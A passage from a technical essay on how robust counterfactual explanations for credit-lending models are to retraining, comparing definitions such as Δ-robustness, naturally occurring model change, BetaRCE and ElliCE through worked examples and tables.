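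The usual argument from liability doesn't support soundness either. Jiang et al. and Marzari et al. describe a lender that becomes liable for conflicting statements when it rejects someone who has done what it recommended. This is a reason to require that every allowed model accept x', but a lender that also starts accepting x hasn't broken any promise.

Soundness matters more when the purpose is explanation. Black and colleagues distinguish using a counterfactual as instructions for recourse from using it to check that a decision is well justified. Leofante similarly lists "Why is it denied?" and "How do I get accepted?" as separate questions. The applicant may want to know whether the lender rejected them because of their income or because of an accident of training. If every allowed model rejects them at £30,000 and accepts them at £45,000, the difference in income matters under all of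 them. If some models accept them at both incomes, the difference doesn't affect those models' decisions. Jiang and colleagues cite Leif Hancox-Li's related argument that explanations should hold across different models if the aim is to find real patterns in the world.

Someone contesting a decision could use a failed soundness check as evidence. When the bound limits how far any single parameter can move (p = ∞), a failed check means some allowed model would have accepted the same application. This is a good reason for a lender to report the result, but not a reason to withhold the advice.

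With more than two classes, the strict definition excludes more than it needs to. Suppose a lender can reject an application, accept it or refer it to a member of staff. If a changed model refers x instead of rejecting it, and still accepts x', then x has changed class and Δ is unsound. But the recommended change still turns an application that isn't accepted into one that is. Requiring that no allowed model put x in the desired class would be enough to preserve that contrast.

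### Applicants close to acceptance

The two-feature logistic model σ(−x₁ + x₂), with the applicant at [0.7, 0.5], makes the limits of soundness easy to calculate. With p = ∞, the allowed model most favourable to this applicant raises both weights by δ. The highest raw score is then

(−1 + δ) × 0.7 + (1 + δ) × 0.5 = −0.2 + 1.2δ.

The applicant stays below the threshold only if the highest raw score is negative, so Δ is sound only for δ below 1/6. At δ = 0.1 that score is −0.08, so Δ is sound. Because [0.7, 0.86] also passed the interval test at that radius, it is strictly Δ-robust.

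At δ = 0.2 the highest raw score is 0.04, so some allowed model accepts the original application. No choice of x' can change this, because x' doesn't appear in the condition. Yet the point [0.5, 0.8] would still be good advice. Its lowest raw score is −1.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.04, so every allowed model accepts it. The 2022 algorithm would never search for this point, because it checks soundness first and, if the check fails, reports that it can find no robust counterfactual.

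Very few models cause the failure. If both weights vary independently and uniformly within 0.2 of their old values, 1 model in 70 accepts the original application x. The other 69 reject x and accept [0.5, 0.8], as the strict definition requires.

If a linear model has no constant term and gives x a negative raw score, Δ is sound for x when δ is less than the absolute value of that score divided by the sum of the absolute values of x's features. The next table applies this to four applicants with x₁ = 0.7. At δ = 0.1, all four can get a Δ-robust counterfactual by raising x₂ to about 0.856.

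| x₂ | Score | Δ is sound for δ below | Increase in x₂ needed at δ = 0.1 | Strictly Δ-robust at δ = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.400 | 0.556 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.167 | 0.356 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.475 | 0.077 | 0.256 | No |
| 0.65 | 0.488 | 0.037 | 0.206 | No |

The strict rule fails first for the applicants closest to acceptance, who need to change the least. All four applicants would receive the same target, equally protected against rejection, but under the strict rule only the two furthest from that target would count as having a robust counterfactual.

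Whether an applicant loses the guarantee depends on both their score and how much the allowed changes can move it. For an applicant at [0.1, 0], Δ stays sound at any radius below 1, even though they score 0.475, like the third applicant in the table. Their features are so small that changes to the weights hardly affect their score.

Whether Δ is sound depends on the applicant, so soundness is a questionable test of whether the allowed changes are small. For an applicant at [0.7, 0.69], Δ is already unsound at δ = 0.01, a radius that would be small by any ordinary standard.

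The requirement also affected the experiments in the 2022 paper. Jiang and colleagues retrained their networks on growing portions of new data and looked for the largest radius at which Δ was sound for at least 50 test cases. On all four datasets, retraining on all the new data moved the parameters further than this radius, so the certificates did not cover that change. The counterfactuals from their best method still all stayed valid for a network trained on the old and new data together. This result comes from only one new network per dataset, but it suggests that counterfactuals can stay valid well beyond the radius at which soundness fails. The main experiments report only radii at which Δ is sound, so they provide little evidence about applicants near the boundary.

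Part of the strictness comes from the interval test. With p = 2, no model within Euclidean distance 0.2 of the logistic model accepts [0.7, 0.5]. The radius would have to reach about 0.23 to include one that does. But the definition of soundness uses the wider intervals, so Δ counts as unsound once the radius reaches 1/6.

A lender could avoid choosing between the two definitions by reporting two radii. With p = ∞, every allowed model rejects the applicant at [0.7, 0.5] for δ below 0.167 and accepts the counterfactual at [0.5, 0.8] for δ up to about 0.23. The explanation therefore holds up to the smaller radius, and the advice holds up to the larger one.

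### What other definitions require at x

ROAR does not constrain the class of x under changed models. The explained input enters the objective only through the cost of moving from x to x', while the worst-case loss depends on x' alone. This fits Upadhyay and colleagues' aim that a bank should be able to approve any new application that fully carries out its recommendations. They use "counterfactual explanation" and "recourse" interchangeably, so they have no separate standard for explanations.

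RobX doesn't constrain the class of x either. Dutta and colleagues want a counterfactual that is close to x, realistic and still accepted after the model changes. They also discuss an alternative that completely separates advice from explanation. A lender could keep a record of past counterfactuals and accept anyone who matches one, even if the new model would reject them. The advice would then always work, but the applicant's features would no longer explain the decision, since someone with almost the same features could be rejected for not matching the record. Dutta and colleagues object to this unfairness and to the amount of storage the record would need.

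Black and colleagues measure how often changed models give x' a different class, but not whether x keeps its class. That suits recourse but is incomplete for their other purpose, checking whether a decision is well justified. Marzari and colleagues also omit soundness when they restate Δ-robustness, although Leofante co-wrote both their paper and the 2022 paper that introduced the requirement.

A similar requirement appears in work on model multiplicity. Leofante presents a method to find a counterfactual that works for several equally accurate models at once, and its main lemma assumes that they all give x the same class. This assumption is easier to justify here than for retraining, because if the models are all available at the same time and disagree about the original application, there is no agreed rejection to explain.

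The definition of a naturally occurring change falls between these positions. Hamman and colleagues require the expected score at x to equal the original model's score, but they don't require each changed model to keep x in its class. If x scores 0.45 and retraining moves that score up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, half of the changed models accept the original application.

The variance condition does limit how often this can happen if x is realistic, as real applications usually are. The Cantelli bound on the share of changed models that reject x' also applies to the share that accept x, with 0.5 − m(x) as the margin. With ν = 0.01, at most 9% of changed models accept the applicant on £30,000, who scores 0.18 under the invented income model. For an applicant who scores 0.45, the limit is 80%.

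## Must the expected prediction stay exactly the same?

By definition, a naturally occurring model change leaves the expected score unchanged at every input, so the condition E[M(u)] = m(u) applies at the counterfactual x' as well as at the explained input. In the proof of Theorem 1, Hamman and colleagues use this condition only to show that the differences between m and M around x' average to zero. But the condition is strong enough to give a guarantee by itself, and ordinary retraining probably violates it.

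### A guarantee from the expectation alone

Suppose a share p of the changed models reject x'. Those models score it below 0.5, and the others score it at most 1. The average score is then at most 0.5p + (1 − p), or 1 − p/2. The condition sets this average equal to m(x'), so

p ≤ 2(1 − m(x')).

At most 10% of changed models can reject a counterfactual that scores 0.95, and at most 2% can reject one that scores 0.99. This bound needs no Lipschitz constant, variance limit, sampled points or side assumption. In the earlier example with 20 features, Theorem 1 needed an average score of 0.99 around x', and for a score at that level the expectation condition alone already limits rejection to 2% of changed models. The bound is weak at lower scores. It allows up to 40% of changed models to reject a counterfactual that scores 0.8, and all of them to reject one that scores 0.5.

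The bound conflicts with an observation by Hamman and colleagues. On a small artificial dataset, their base network overfitted to a few training points and gave high scores to patches where other networks did not. They warn that retraining would invalidate counterfactuals in these patches even where m(x') is high, and they designed the stability measure partly to avoid such patches. But if most retrained networks reject a point, its expected score is below 0.75. A base score of 0.95 at that point would violate the expectation condition, so the definition excludes the cases that the stability measure is supposed to detect.

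Their test of the plain score m(x') on German credit data provides a rough check of this condition. With a threshold of 0.9, the condition implies that at least 80% of counterfactuals should stay valid on average. The 79.5% mentioned earlier is too close to 80% to be strong evidence against it. But when the search started from the closest counterfactuals by Euclidean distance instead of total change, only 71.0% stayed valid. The other 29% scored below 0.5, so the average score after retraining was below 0.855, a fall of more than 0.045. However, some searches may have reached their step limit before the score reached 0.9, which would weaken this evidence.

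### Why retrained models need not centre on the old one

When a lender retrains from a new seed, the base model is itself one of the networks that training could have produced. Suppose half of all seeds give an applicant a score of 0.4 and the other half give 0.6. The average is 0.5, but the base model's score is either 0.4 or 0.6, so the condition fails in both cases.

A particular base model could happen to equal the average of all the networks. But if the condition held for every network the lender might have trained first, they would all equal that average, and therefore each other, so retraining from a new seed would change nothing.

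Kostrzewa and Zięba measured an average score difference of 0.036 for reseeded networks. If scores at each input are roughly normally distributed across seeds, two networks differ from each other by √2 times as much, on average, as one network differs from the mean. A typical base score would therefore be about 0.025 away from the expected score.

The gap is likely to be larger at a counterfactual, because the search selects points that the base model scores highly. Suppose two candidate counterfactuals are the same distance from x, and across seeds each scores 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, independently of the other. If the base model gives one 0.6 and the other 0.4, the search returns the one with 0.6, but that point's expected score after retraining is only 0.5. Even if the base model's errors cancel out over all inputs, they don't cancel out over the points the search selects, because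 it favors points whose scores are too high.

The results for closest counterfactuals are mixed on this point. About half would stay valid if retrained scores were spread evenly around 0.5. When Hamman and colleagues measured closeness by Euclidean distance, between 13.5% and 26.6% stayed valid on four datasets and 50% on a fifth. When they measured it by total change, 38% to 81% stayed valid. The low figures suggest that scores tend to fall, but the average could still be 0.5 if many models scored x' slightly lower and a few scored it much higher.

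The condition fails for deterministic retraining, as it did for the fixed increase in one weight. If a lender deletes one customer's record and retrains with the same seed and settings, the condition holds only if the deletion changes no predictions.

### The case for the condition

One defence of the condition is that it rules out only changes with a predictable direction. Before retraining, a lender usually doesn't know whether an applicant's score will rise or fall. If it had reason to expect a fall, it could lower the score now. On this view, the current score is the best available forecast of the next one.

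This argument holds exactly for an ideal Bayesian lender, who keeps a probability distribution over possible parameters and scores each applicant by averaging the model's predictions over that distribution. The expected score from a model drawn from this distribution equals the current score. The expected score after updating on new data also equals the current score, provided that the data arrive with the probabilities the lender expects. Neither result applies to an ordinary neural network, because it is a single set of parameters.

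Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, use Bayesian models of this kind but let the average move when new data arrive. They look for counterfactuals with a high average score and a low variance across parameter draws. If KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution over parameters departs from the old one, they prove that the average score at x' falls by at most

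2√(KL/2).

The factor of 2 is unnecessary because scores lie between 0 and 1. They tested the bound on breast cancer data, adding 1% of the dataset at a time. The largest drop in a single update was from 0.9998 to 0.9974, while the bound allowed a drop of 0.031. The bound is informative here because the updates were tiny, with a KL below 0.0005. Once KL reaches 0.5, the bound allows the score to fall by 1, so it guarantees nothing.

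An exact match is not essential to the guarantees for naturally occurring changes either. Suppose the expected score can fall by up to β at any input. The average difference between m and M around x' is then at most β instead of zero, and the rest of the proof of Theorem 1 still works if the guaranteed score is lowered by β. The simpler bound becomes

p ≤ 2(1 − m(x') + β).

With β = 0.025, at most 15% of changed models reject a counterfactual that scores 0.95, compared with at most 10% under the exact condition. A small drift therefore weakens the guarantee only a little. But the lender needs a value of β for the chosen counterfactual, where the drift is probably larger than average.

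Hamman and colleagues did not make this adjustment in their 2024 journal version. They repeated the expectation condition word for word and still used it to show that the average difference is zero. Their new theorems relax the side assumption instead.

In later work on language models fine-tuned to classify rows of a table, Hamman and colleagues changed the condition. They assume that the fine-tuned models average out to a separate target function, so the model in use is one draw among many. This fits retraining from a new seed much better. But the guarantee is about the target function, whereas an applicant would be scored by another fine-tuned model. The formula also requires about 9,600 sampled points to guarantee with 95% probability that the target's score is no more than 0.1 below the stability score, while the experiments used 30.

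The lender can also estimate the average directly. The method in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* trains 40 models on resampled data, averages their scores, and searches for realistic points where the average is likely to be at least γ (a target level here, not a Lipschitz constant). This target applies to the average score, although the abstract describes γ as the minimum share of models that agree on the desired class. If the average is 0.8, all the models may accept x', or as few as 60% of them. The bound p ≤ 2(1 − γ) still applies if the average at x' is at least γ, whether or not the base model's score equals that average. The search doesn't guarantee that the average reaches γ, because it relies on a learned model of how the data and the averages are related.

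### Generally occurring model change

Xu and Wu call the expectation condition "a bit strict and inconvenient to verify" and replace it with a limit on the average size of the change. For a changed model M, let

D = √(average of (m(u) − M(u))² over the data distribution).

This is the root-mean-square difference between the two models' scores, which mathematicians call the L2 distance. A generally occurring model change meets three conditions:

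1. **Expectation:** E[D] ≤ ρ, where the expectation is over the models that retraining might produce.
2. **Sub-Gaussian tail:** D rarely exceeds its expected value by much. The probability that it does so by more than t·s is at most exp(−t²/2), as for a normal distribution with standard deviation s.
3. **Lipschitz bound:** every changed model is γ-Lipschitz, as before.

The new expectation condition allows systematic drift. If retraining always lowers every score by 0.02, then D is always 0.02 and s is zero. The tail condition excludes nothing unless the lender also chooses a small s, because any quantity between 0 and 1 satisfies it with s = 0.5.

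Every naturally occurring change also meets this definition for suitable constants, because the original conditions limit the expected squared difference to ν at each realistic input, which makes E[D] at most √ν. But a change that meets the new definition may not be naturally occurring, since the definition limits only an average over the data. With D = 0.05, the scores of 1% of applicants could change by 0.5.

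Xu and Wu's main theorem again uses the stability R(x'), the average of m(Xᵢ) − γ‖Xᵢ − x'‖ over k sampled points around the counterfactual. For any positive ε and t, the theorem guarantees that

M(x') > R(x') − ε − κ(ρ + t·s),

except with probability at most 2exp(−kε²/2) + exp(−t²/2). The factor κ compares the distribution of the sampled points with the distribution of the data.

The proof has four steps:

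1. As in Theorem 1, the Lipschitz bound gives M(x') ≥ R(x') − Z, where Z is the average of m(Xᵢ) − M(Xᵢ) over the sampled points.
2. Fix one changed model. The expected value of Z over all possible samples is the average difference between m and M around x'. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most κD.
3. Replacing one sampled point moves Z by at most 2/k. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result for quantities that depend only slightly on each of many independent inputs, then limits how often Z exceeds its expected value by ε or more.
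4. The tail condition limits how often D exceeds ρ + t·s. Adding the two failure probabilities gives the result.

(One line of the published proof has a set inclusion the wrong way round, but the Lipschitz bound gives the direction that the theorem needs.)

The theorem no longer requires the expected prediction to stay exactly the same, and it drops the variance condition. It also drops the side assumption that each changed model has nearly the same average score as the base model around x', because step 2 derives a limit on that difference. The sampled points no longer have to come from a normal distribution.

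But Xu and Wu's theorem also requires the sampled points to fall only where the data distribution has nonzero probability. The noise in Hamman and colleagues' experiments breaks this requirement. They scaled features to between 0 and 1, and Gaussian noise can push a point outside that range, where there are no data and κ is undefined. The theorem is therefore not a strict extension of Theorem 1, although Xu and Wu present it as one.

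It also needs more samples. With 1,000 points and ε = 0.05, the first failure term alone is 57%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 4,200 points, which still takes little compute for a small network.

### Small changes to the training data

Xu and Wu apply their theorem to a lender that trains on n records in a fixed order, with one gradient step per record. The lender then replaces the last r records and trains again from the same starting parameters. This retraining is deterministic, so it is naturally occurring only if it changes no prediction. Xu and Wu show that the change in predictions is nevertheless limited:

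1. Both runs start from the same parameters and see the same first n − r records, so they stay identical up to that point.
2. The gradient of the loss has length at most L. In each remaining step, the two sets of parameters can therefore move apart by at most 2L times the step size. If the last r step sizes add up to A, the final distance is at most 2LA.
3. The loss on any record then differs by at most L times that distance, or 2L²A.
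4. Xu and Wu assume that a difference in scores always produces a difference in loss at least ξ times as large. The scores therefore differ by at most 2L²A/ξ at every input.

The result is stated for convex losses, which have no separate local minima, but these steps don't use convexity. Convexity would matter if the replaced records came earlier in the training order, because without it, training on the shared records afterwards could drive the two models further apart.

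Xu and Wu put the final limit into their theorem, which multiplies the limit by κ and includes the distance penalty. The resulting guarantee is weaker than step 4. If no score anywhere can move by more than C, then M(x') is at least m(x') − C, and the lender needs neither sampled points nor κ.

A logistic model shows how much the indirect derivation loosens the bound. Suppose the feature and parameter vectors have length at most 1, the step size is 0.01, and the lender replaces ten records. Then L is about 0.73, and the parameters move by at most 0.146. The raw score moves by no more than that, and the final score by at most a quarter as much, or 0.037. Any counterfactual that scores at least 0.54 therefore stays valid. Xu and Wu's formula allows the score to move by 0.40, even before multiplying by κ.

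### The price of averaging over the data

The factor κ is the root-mean-square, over the data, of the probability density of the sampled points divided by that of the data. κ equals 1 if the two distributions are the same, and grows as the sampled points concentrate in a region that holds little of the data.

Suppose data is spread evenly over a unit cube with ten features, and points are sampled evenly from a smaller cube of side 0.5 around x'. The smaller cube holds 0.5¹⁰ of the data, or 1 case in 1,024, and κ is the square root of 1,024, which is 32. If the average difference ρ is 0.05, the theorem subtracts 32 × 0.05 = 1.6 from the stability, which guarantees nothing because scores cannot exceed 1.

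More realistic differences do not help much. The next table uses 0.036, the average absolute difference that Kostrzewa and Zięba measured for reseeded networks. The true deduction would be at least this large, because a root-mean-square difference is never smaller than the average absolute difference.

| Features | κ for a cube of side 0.5 | Deduction from stability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.07 |
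| 5 | 5.7 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 11.3 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 32 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 37 |

A deduction above 0.5 makes a guarantee impossible, even for a counterfactual surrounded by scores of 1. At this ρ, every deduction for eight or more features is above 0.5. For small random changes to the parameters, Kostrzewa and Zięba measured an average difference of only 0.007. The deduction for ten features is then 0.22, which is low enough for a guarantee to be possible.

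Sampling from a larger cube reduces κ but increases the distance penalty. With ten features, ρ = 0.05 and a Lipschitz bound of 1, the two deductions total at least 0.87, whatever the size of the cube.

Xu and Wu list κ first among the things they want to improve and suggest using information geometry, which studies distances between probability distributions. A better formula would not solve the problem in this example, because the definition allows changes aimed at one applicant. Suppose the base model gives a score of 1 everywhere within 0.5 of a counterfactual x' at the centre of the ten-feature cube. As in the earlier example of a targeted change, a lender could lower the score around x' just enough to reject the applicant, and no more steeply than a Lipschitz bound of 1 allows. The new model's root-mean-square difference from the old one would be only about 0.003, less than a tenth of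 the difference measured for reseeded networks, because so few of the data lie near x'. To exclude such a change without requiring the expected score to stay exactly the same, a definition would have to limit how much the score can change at or around x'.

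## Can the allowed changes be defined by data or training instead?

A lender may not know how far its parameters will move or how much its scores will vary, but it usually knows why it retrains. It can therefore define the allowed changes by their cause, such as a new random seed or new records. It can also define them by performance, allowing any model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. Some of these definitions can cover new architectures and networks trained from scratch. But the lender has to describe its future retraining accurately, because a guarantee holds only for the process described.

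### Drawing models from a named process

*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) lets the user list the changes that retraining may involve. It defines the space of admissible models as the probability distribution over all the models that a complete retraining with those changes could produce. In the experiments, one space varied only the seed, another resampled the training data with replacement (the bootstrap), and a third varied the network's depth from three to five layers and its width from 64 to 256 neurons per layer. The paper's method, BetaRCE, uses only the models' decisions, so it also works for decision trees.

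The survival rate of a counterfactual x' is the probability that a model drawn from this space accepts it. BetaRCE tests it in four steps:

1. Train k models drawn from the space.
2. Count how many of them accept x'.
3. Combine the count with a prior, which describes how likely each survival rate seemed beforehand. The result is a Beta distribution over survival rates.
4. Find the rate that the true survival rate exceeds with the chosen confidence. If it is at least as high as the user requires, x' passes.

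Suppose that all of 32 models accept x'. With a uniform prior, which treats every survival rate as equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true rate is below r is now r³³. Setting this to 0.05 gives

r = 0.05^(1/33) ≈ 0.913.

The lender can therefore be 95% confident that at least 91.3% of the admissible models accept x'. If one of the 32 models rejects x', the bound drops to 86.4%, so all 32 must accept it to show a survival rate of at least 90%.

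The formula behind APΔS gives almost the same bound, 0.911, for 32 draws. But APΔS moves parameters at random inside a box, whereas BetaRCE retrains the model, so BetaRCE's bound applies to retraining.

The prior also affects the result. The published algorithm uses the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to survival rates near 0 and 1 and raises the bound for 32 acceptances to about 0.94. A lookup table in the appendix is supposed to use the same prior, but its values match a uniform prior, and its column for 95% confidence contains 97.5% bounds. A lender who relies on the table therefore gets a more conservative bound than intended.

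To find a counterfactual that passes, BetaRCE starts from one produced by another method and tries random points at growing distances from it. It tests every candidate for every applicant on the same k models. This saves a lot of training, but it weakens the guarantee, because the Beta calculation treats x' as the only point tested. A point with a true survival rate of 85% has a 0.6% chance of passing all 32 tests, so if the search tries many such points, one may pass by luck.

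The experiments suggest that this matters. Stępka and colleagues required a survival rate of 90% at 95% confidence, then tested the counterfactuals on newly trained models from the same space. They tried three spaces with two starting methods each, and in three of the six combinations the average survival rate across datasets was below 90%. The lowest was 84.7%. Stępka and colleagues attribute a similar shortfall on one dataset to the confidence level. But even if 5% of the counterfactuals never survived and the rest survived exactly 90% of the time, the average would be 85.5%, which is still above the lowest result. A lender could avoid the problem by testing the final counterfactual on 32 models that were not used in the search.

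The consensus method from *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* aims to find a nearby x' whose average score across its 40 retrained models is at least γ. It uses a normalising flow, a type of generative model, to find an x' that is typical of training cases with averages that high.

The search doesn't run the base model or any of the 40 models on x' itself, so where high-scoring and low-scoring cases overlap, x' can be typical of the high-scoring ones and still get a low score. In practice, nearly all the counterfactuals were valid for the base model, and γ controlled how robust they were. On home-equity loan data, raising γ from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the survival rate on networks trained on other data from 92.9% to 97.7%, and the total change required of the applicant from 2.2 to 3.2. A lender could add a formal guarantee by testing the method's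 output on fresh models and applying the Beta calculation.

### Bounding the change in the data

A lender could instead specify how different its next dataset might be. The Wasserstein distance between two datasets is the smallest average distance that cases could move to turn one dataset into the other. A Wasserstein ball contains every dataset within a given distance of the current one.

Suppose a lender sets its minimum income at £45,000, halfway between the average income of customers who defaulted (£35,000) and of those who repaid (£55,000). If each group's incomes can shift by up to £1,000 in Wasserstein distance, neither average can rise by more than £1,000. The new minimum is therefore at most £46,000, and an applicant who reaches that income will meet it under any allowed shift. The lender can check whether the £1,000 limit is realistic by comparing data from past years.

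This example works because a simple formula connects the data to the decision. A neural network has no such formula, and nobody can retrain it on every dataset in the ball. *Probabilistic Framework for Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations Under Data Shifts* perturbs the data within a Wasserstein ball using a linearised scheme, then uses random sampling to estimate how likely a counterfactual is to stay valid. The user chooses a tolerance for data shifts that suits the domain. A ball doesn't assign probabilities to the datasets inside it, so the estimate also depends on how the method samples them.

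The paper calls its framework "equivalent in spirit" to bounding the parameters. In the income example, a ball around the data became a range for the minimum income, the model's only parameter. The paper also reports higher validity and smaller required changes than with parameter-bounding methods.

*Robust Bayesian Recourse* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2022) is an earlier method that also uses Wasserstein balls but gives a different kind of guarantee. It samples points near the decision boundary, labels them with the current classifier, and uses them to estimate the odds that a case at any given location belongs to the rejected group rather than the accepted one. It then lets both groups of points shift within Wasserstein balls and chooses the x' with the lowest worst-case odds.

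If those odds are 1 to 3, x' has at least a 75% chance of belonging to the accepted group under every allowed shift. This doesn't mean the next model has a 75% chance of accepting x', because the method never trains a classifier on the shifted points. The labels come from the current model, so new evidence about which customers repay doesn't directly affect the result. The user chooses the radii of both balls, and the method doesn't connect them to a particular amount of retraining.

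### Bounding the distribution of new parameters

Retraining can have several causes, each with its own effect on the parameters. *Distributionally Robust Recourse Action* (Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen, 2023) treats the future parameters of a linear model as random, with a separate distribution for each type of change. One distribution might describe the parameters after routine retraining, and another the parameters after a recession. The lender supplies the mean and covariance of each distribution, a weight for how often that type of change occurs, and a radius that allows for errors in the mean and covariance. The method, DiRRAc, then searches within a set distance of x for the x' with the lowest worst-case probability of rejection.

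For a single type of change, suppose that retraining gives x' a raw score with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3. If these figures are exact, the worst-case probability of rejection is

0.3² / (0.3² + 1²) ≈ 8.3%,

which is the Cantelli bound again. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the probability would be only 0.04%, but DiRRAc doesn't assume any particular shape. If the mean and standard deviation may be wrong by a combined 0.1, the worst case rises to 14%. With several types of change, the bound is the weighted average of their worst cases.

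A lender could estimate the means and covariances from past retraining, but it would have little basis for estimating them for a type of change it has never experienced. For neural networks, DiRRAc, like ROAR, approximates the network with a linear model, so its bound doesn't apply to the network itself.

Duell and Fan's Bayesian method, PSCE (Probabilistically Safe Counterfactual Explanations), also uses a distribution over parameters. They limit the fall in the average score to 2√(KL/2), where KL measures the size of the update. If x' starts with an average score of 0.95, its average stays at or above 0.5 as long as KL is at most 0.10125. The factor of 2 is unnecessary, and dropping it raises the maximum KL to 0.405. A lender that decides by the average score is certain to accept x' after any update within this maximum.

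But the lender doesn't know KL until it has updated the model, and in a large network KL can grow quickly. Suppose the parameters have independent normal distributions, and an update moves the mean of each by just 1% of its standard deviation. With 10,000 parameters, KL is then

10,000 × 0.01² / 2 = 0.5,

which exceeds both limits. In their main tests of the bound, Duell and Fan updated only the final layer, with a learning rate of 0.00001, and they conclude that a small learning rate is necessary for a meaningful bound. Retraining a whole network would probably exceed it.

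Their second theorem, which limits the variance, is useful over an even smaller range of KL. It allows the variance to rise by up to 6√(KL/2). The variance of a score between 0 and 1 can never exceed 0.25, so this limit is uninformative once KL passes about 0.0035.

### Allowing every model that fits nearly as well

A bound on the parameters can include models that predict badly. Defining the allowed models by performance excludes them. Let L(θ) be the average loss on the training data of a model with parameters θ, and let θ̂ be the parameters with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set contains every θ with

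L(θ) ≤ L(θ̂) + ε,

where the lender chooses the tolerance ε.

Computing this set exactly is intractable for most models, so the method in *ElliCE* approximates it. Near its minimum, the loss rises roughly like a quadratic function, so the set is close to the ellipsoid

½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂) ≤ ε.

The matrix H, called the Hessian, measures how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The allowed parameters can move far where the loss is nearly flat, but only a little where it is steep. For a linear model, the lowest raw score that any model in the ellipsoid gives x' is

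θ̂ᵀx' − √(2ε · x'ᵀH⁻¹x').

If this is zero or more, every model in the ellipsoid accepts x'. A lender can check this without a solver.

The invented income model, σ(0.1 × income − 4.5), shows how the tolerance affects the advice. Suppose half of past applicants earned £35,000 and 27% of them repaid, while the other half earned £55,000 and 73% repaid. On this data, the model has the lowest possible loss, about 0.582.

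| Tolerated rise in loss | Income that every model in the ellipsoid accepts |
|---|---|
| 0% | £45,000 |
| 1% | £47,500 |
| 5% | £51,500 |
| 10% | £57,100 |
| 17% | None |

At 17%, the ellipsoid includes a model that ignores income, so no raise can help the applicant. *ElliCE* suggests a 10% rise in loss as a starting point for choosing ε, or a tolerance that captures models within 5% of the original accuracy. For this lender, the 10% rule would add about £12,000 to the recommended raise.

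The guarantee covers the ellipsoid, which only approximates the Rashomon set. At £57,100, the least favourable model in the 10% ellipsoid has a loss about 11% above the minimum, so it lies just outside the true set. In other directions the true set extends beyond the ellipsoid, and the guarantee doesn't cover the models in that extra region.

A clear advantage of the ellipsoid over a parameter radius is that the test gives the same answer after a feature's units change or a neuron is rescaled, because the resulting changes to the parameters and to H cancel. The cancellation is slightly inexact because the method adds a small term to H to keep it invertible. *ElliCE* also proves that no single radius works for some rescaled copies of a two-layer network, because any radius small enough to exclude a model that rejects everyone is too small for changes in the first layer to have a noticeable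 effect.

For neural networks, however, the method freezes every layer except the last. A new seed changes the earlier layers too, so the proof doesn't cover networks retrained from scratch, even those that fit equally well. The evidence for those networks is experimental. *ElliCE* tested counterfactuals for home-equity loan data on retrained networks whose loss was within 10% of the original network's. All of the method's counterfactuals were valid for every retrained network, compared with 83% of T-Rex's, which required slightly smaller changes to the input. The interval certificate also reached 100%, but it required larger changes and took about 135 times as long to compute.

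The Rashomon set also depends on the old training data. A model trained on new data minimises a different loss, so it may fit the old data too poorly to belong to the set. The lender can check this after retraining by calculating the new model's loss on the old data.

### What each definition asks of the lender

The table compares what the lender has to supply with what it gets in return.

| Definition | The lender supplies | What the method samples or bounds | Guarantee |
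|---|---|---|---|
| BetaRCE | Types of retraining and how often each occurs | Samples retrained models | Minimum survival rate, with stated confidence |
| Consensus method | Types of retraining and a target average score | Samples retrained models | None |
| Data-shift framework | Tolerance for changes in the data | Samples data shifts | Estimated probability of staying valid |
| Robust Bayesian recourse | Two radii for shifts in sampled points | Bounds the odds of belonging to the rejected group | Maximum odds, but no bound for the next model |
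| DiRRAc | Mean, covariance, weight and error radius for each type of change | Bounds the probability of rejection | Maximum probability, for linear models |
| PSCE | Size of the update, measured by KL | Bounds the fall in average score | Minimum average score |
| *ElliCE* | Tolerated rise in loss | Bounds the raw score | Valid for every model in the ellipsoid |

BetaRCE can cover new seeds and architectures because the lender can train examples of both, but the result depends on how often the lender samples each. Suppose 95% of the admissible models differ only in their seed and 5% have a new architecture. A counterfactual that every model with a new architecture rejects can still have a survival rate of 95%, which gives it a 19% chance of passing all 32 tests. A lender that expects to change its architecture should therefore test that change separately.

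Stępka and colleagues also tested counterfactuals on types of retraining outside the space they had specified. Counterfactuals designed for new seeds remained valid 91.8% of the time when only the seed changed, and 80.5% of the time when the training data were resampled. Those designed for new architectures remained valid 93.0% of the time when only the seed changed. Protection against one type of change can therefore extend to another, although Stępka and colleagues note that the probabilistic bounds do not apply outside the specified space.

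Resampling is also limited to records the lender already has. If those records all come from years of economic growth, so does every resampled dataset. A counterfactual could pass all 32 tests and still fail once the lender retrains on data from a recession.

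## Which definition fits the models that retraining produces?

Ordinary retraining can move a network's parameters well beyond a certificate's radius without invalidating the counterfactuals. Marzari and colleagues found this on four datasets. They split each dataset in half, trained a base network on the first half, and trained a replacement on both halves. For each base network, they generated 50 counterfactuals with each of several methods, then counted how many remained valid under the replacement.

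The table gives the certificate radius, the largest change in any parameter, and the share of counterfactuals that remained valid under the replacement model. Average distances from the explained input are in brackets.

| Dataset | Radius | Largest movement | Interval test | APΔS | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.11 | 0.27 | 100% (0.212) | 100% (0.077) | 14% (0.078) |
| Air pollution (no2) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 100% (0.059) | 100% (0.042) | 34% (0.074) |
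| Small-business loans | 0.11 | 0.25 | 100% (0.018) | 100% (0.009) | 78% (0.031) |
| Consumer credit | 0.05 | 1.28 | 100% (0.031) | 94% (0.028) | 60% (0.047) |

Every counterfactual that passed the strict interval test survived, although the largest parameter movement was 2.3 to 26 times the radius. Because at least one parameter moved further than the radius, all 50 counterfactuals could have failed without contradicting the certificate, and their survival doesn't confirm it. The experiment shows that these counterfactuals had enough margin for these particular replacements.

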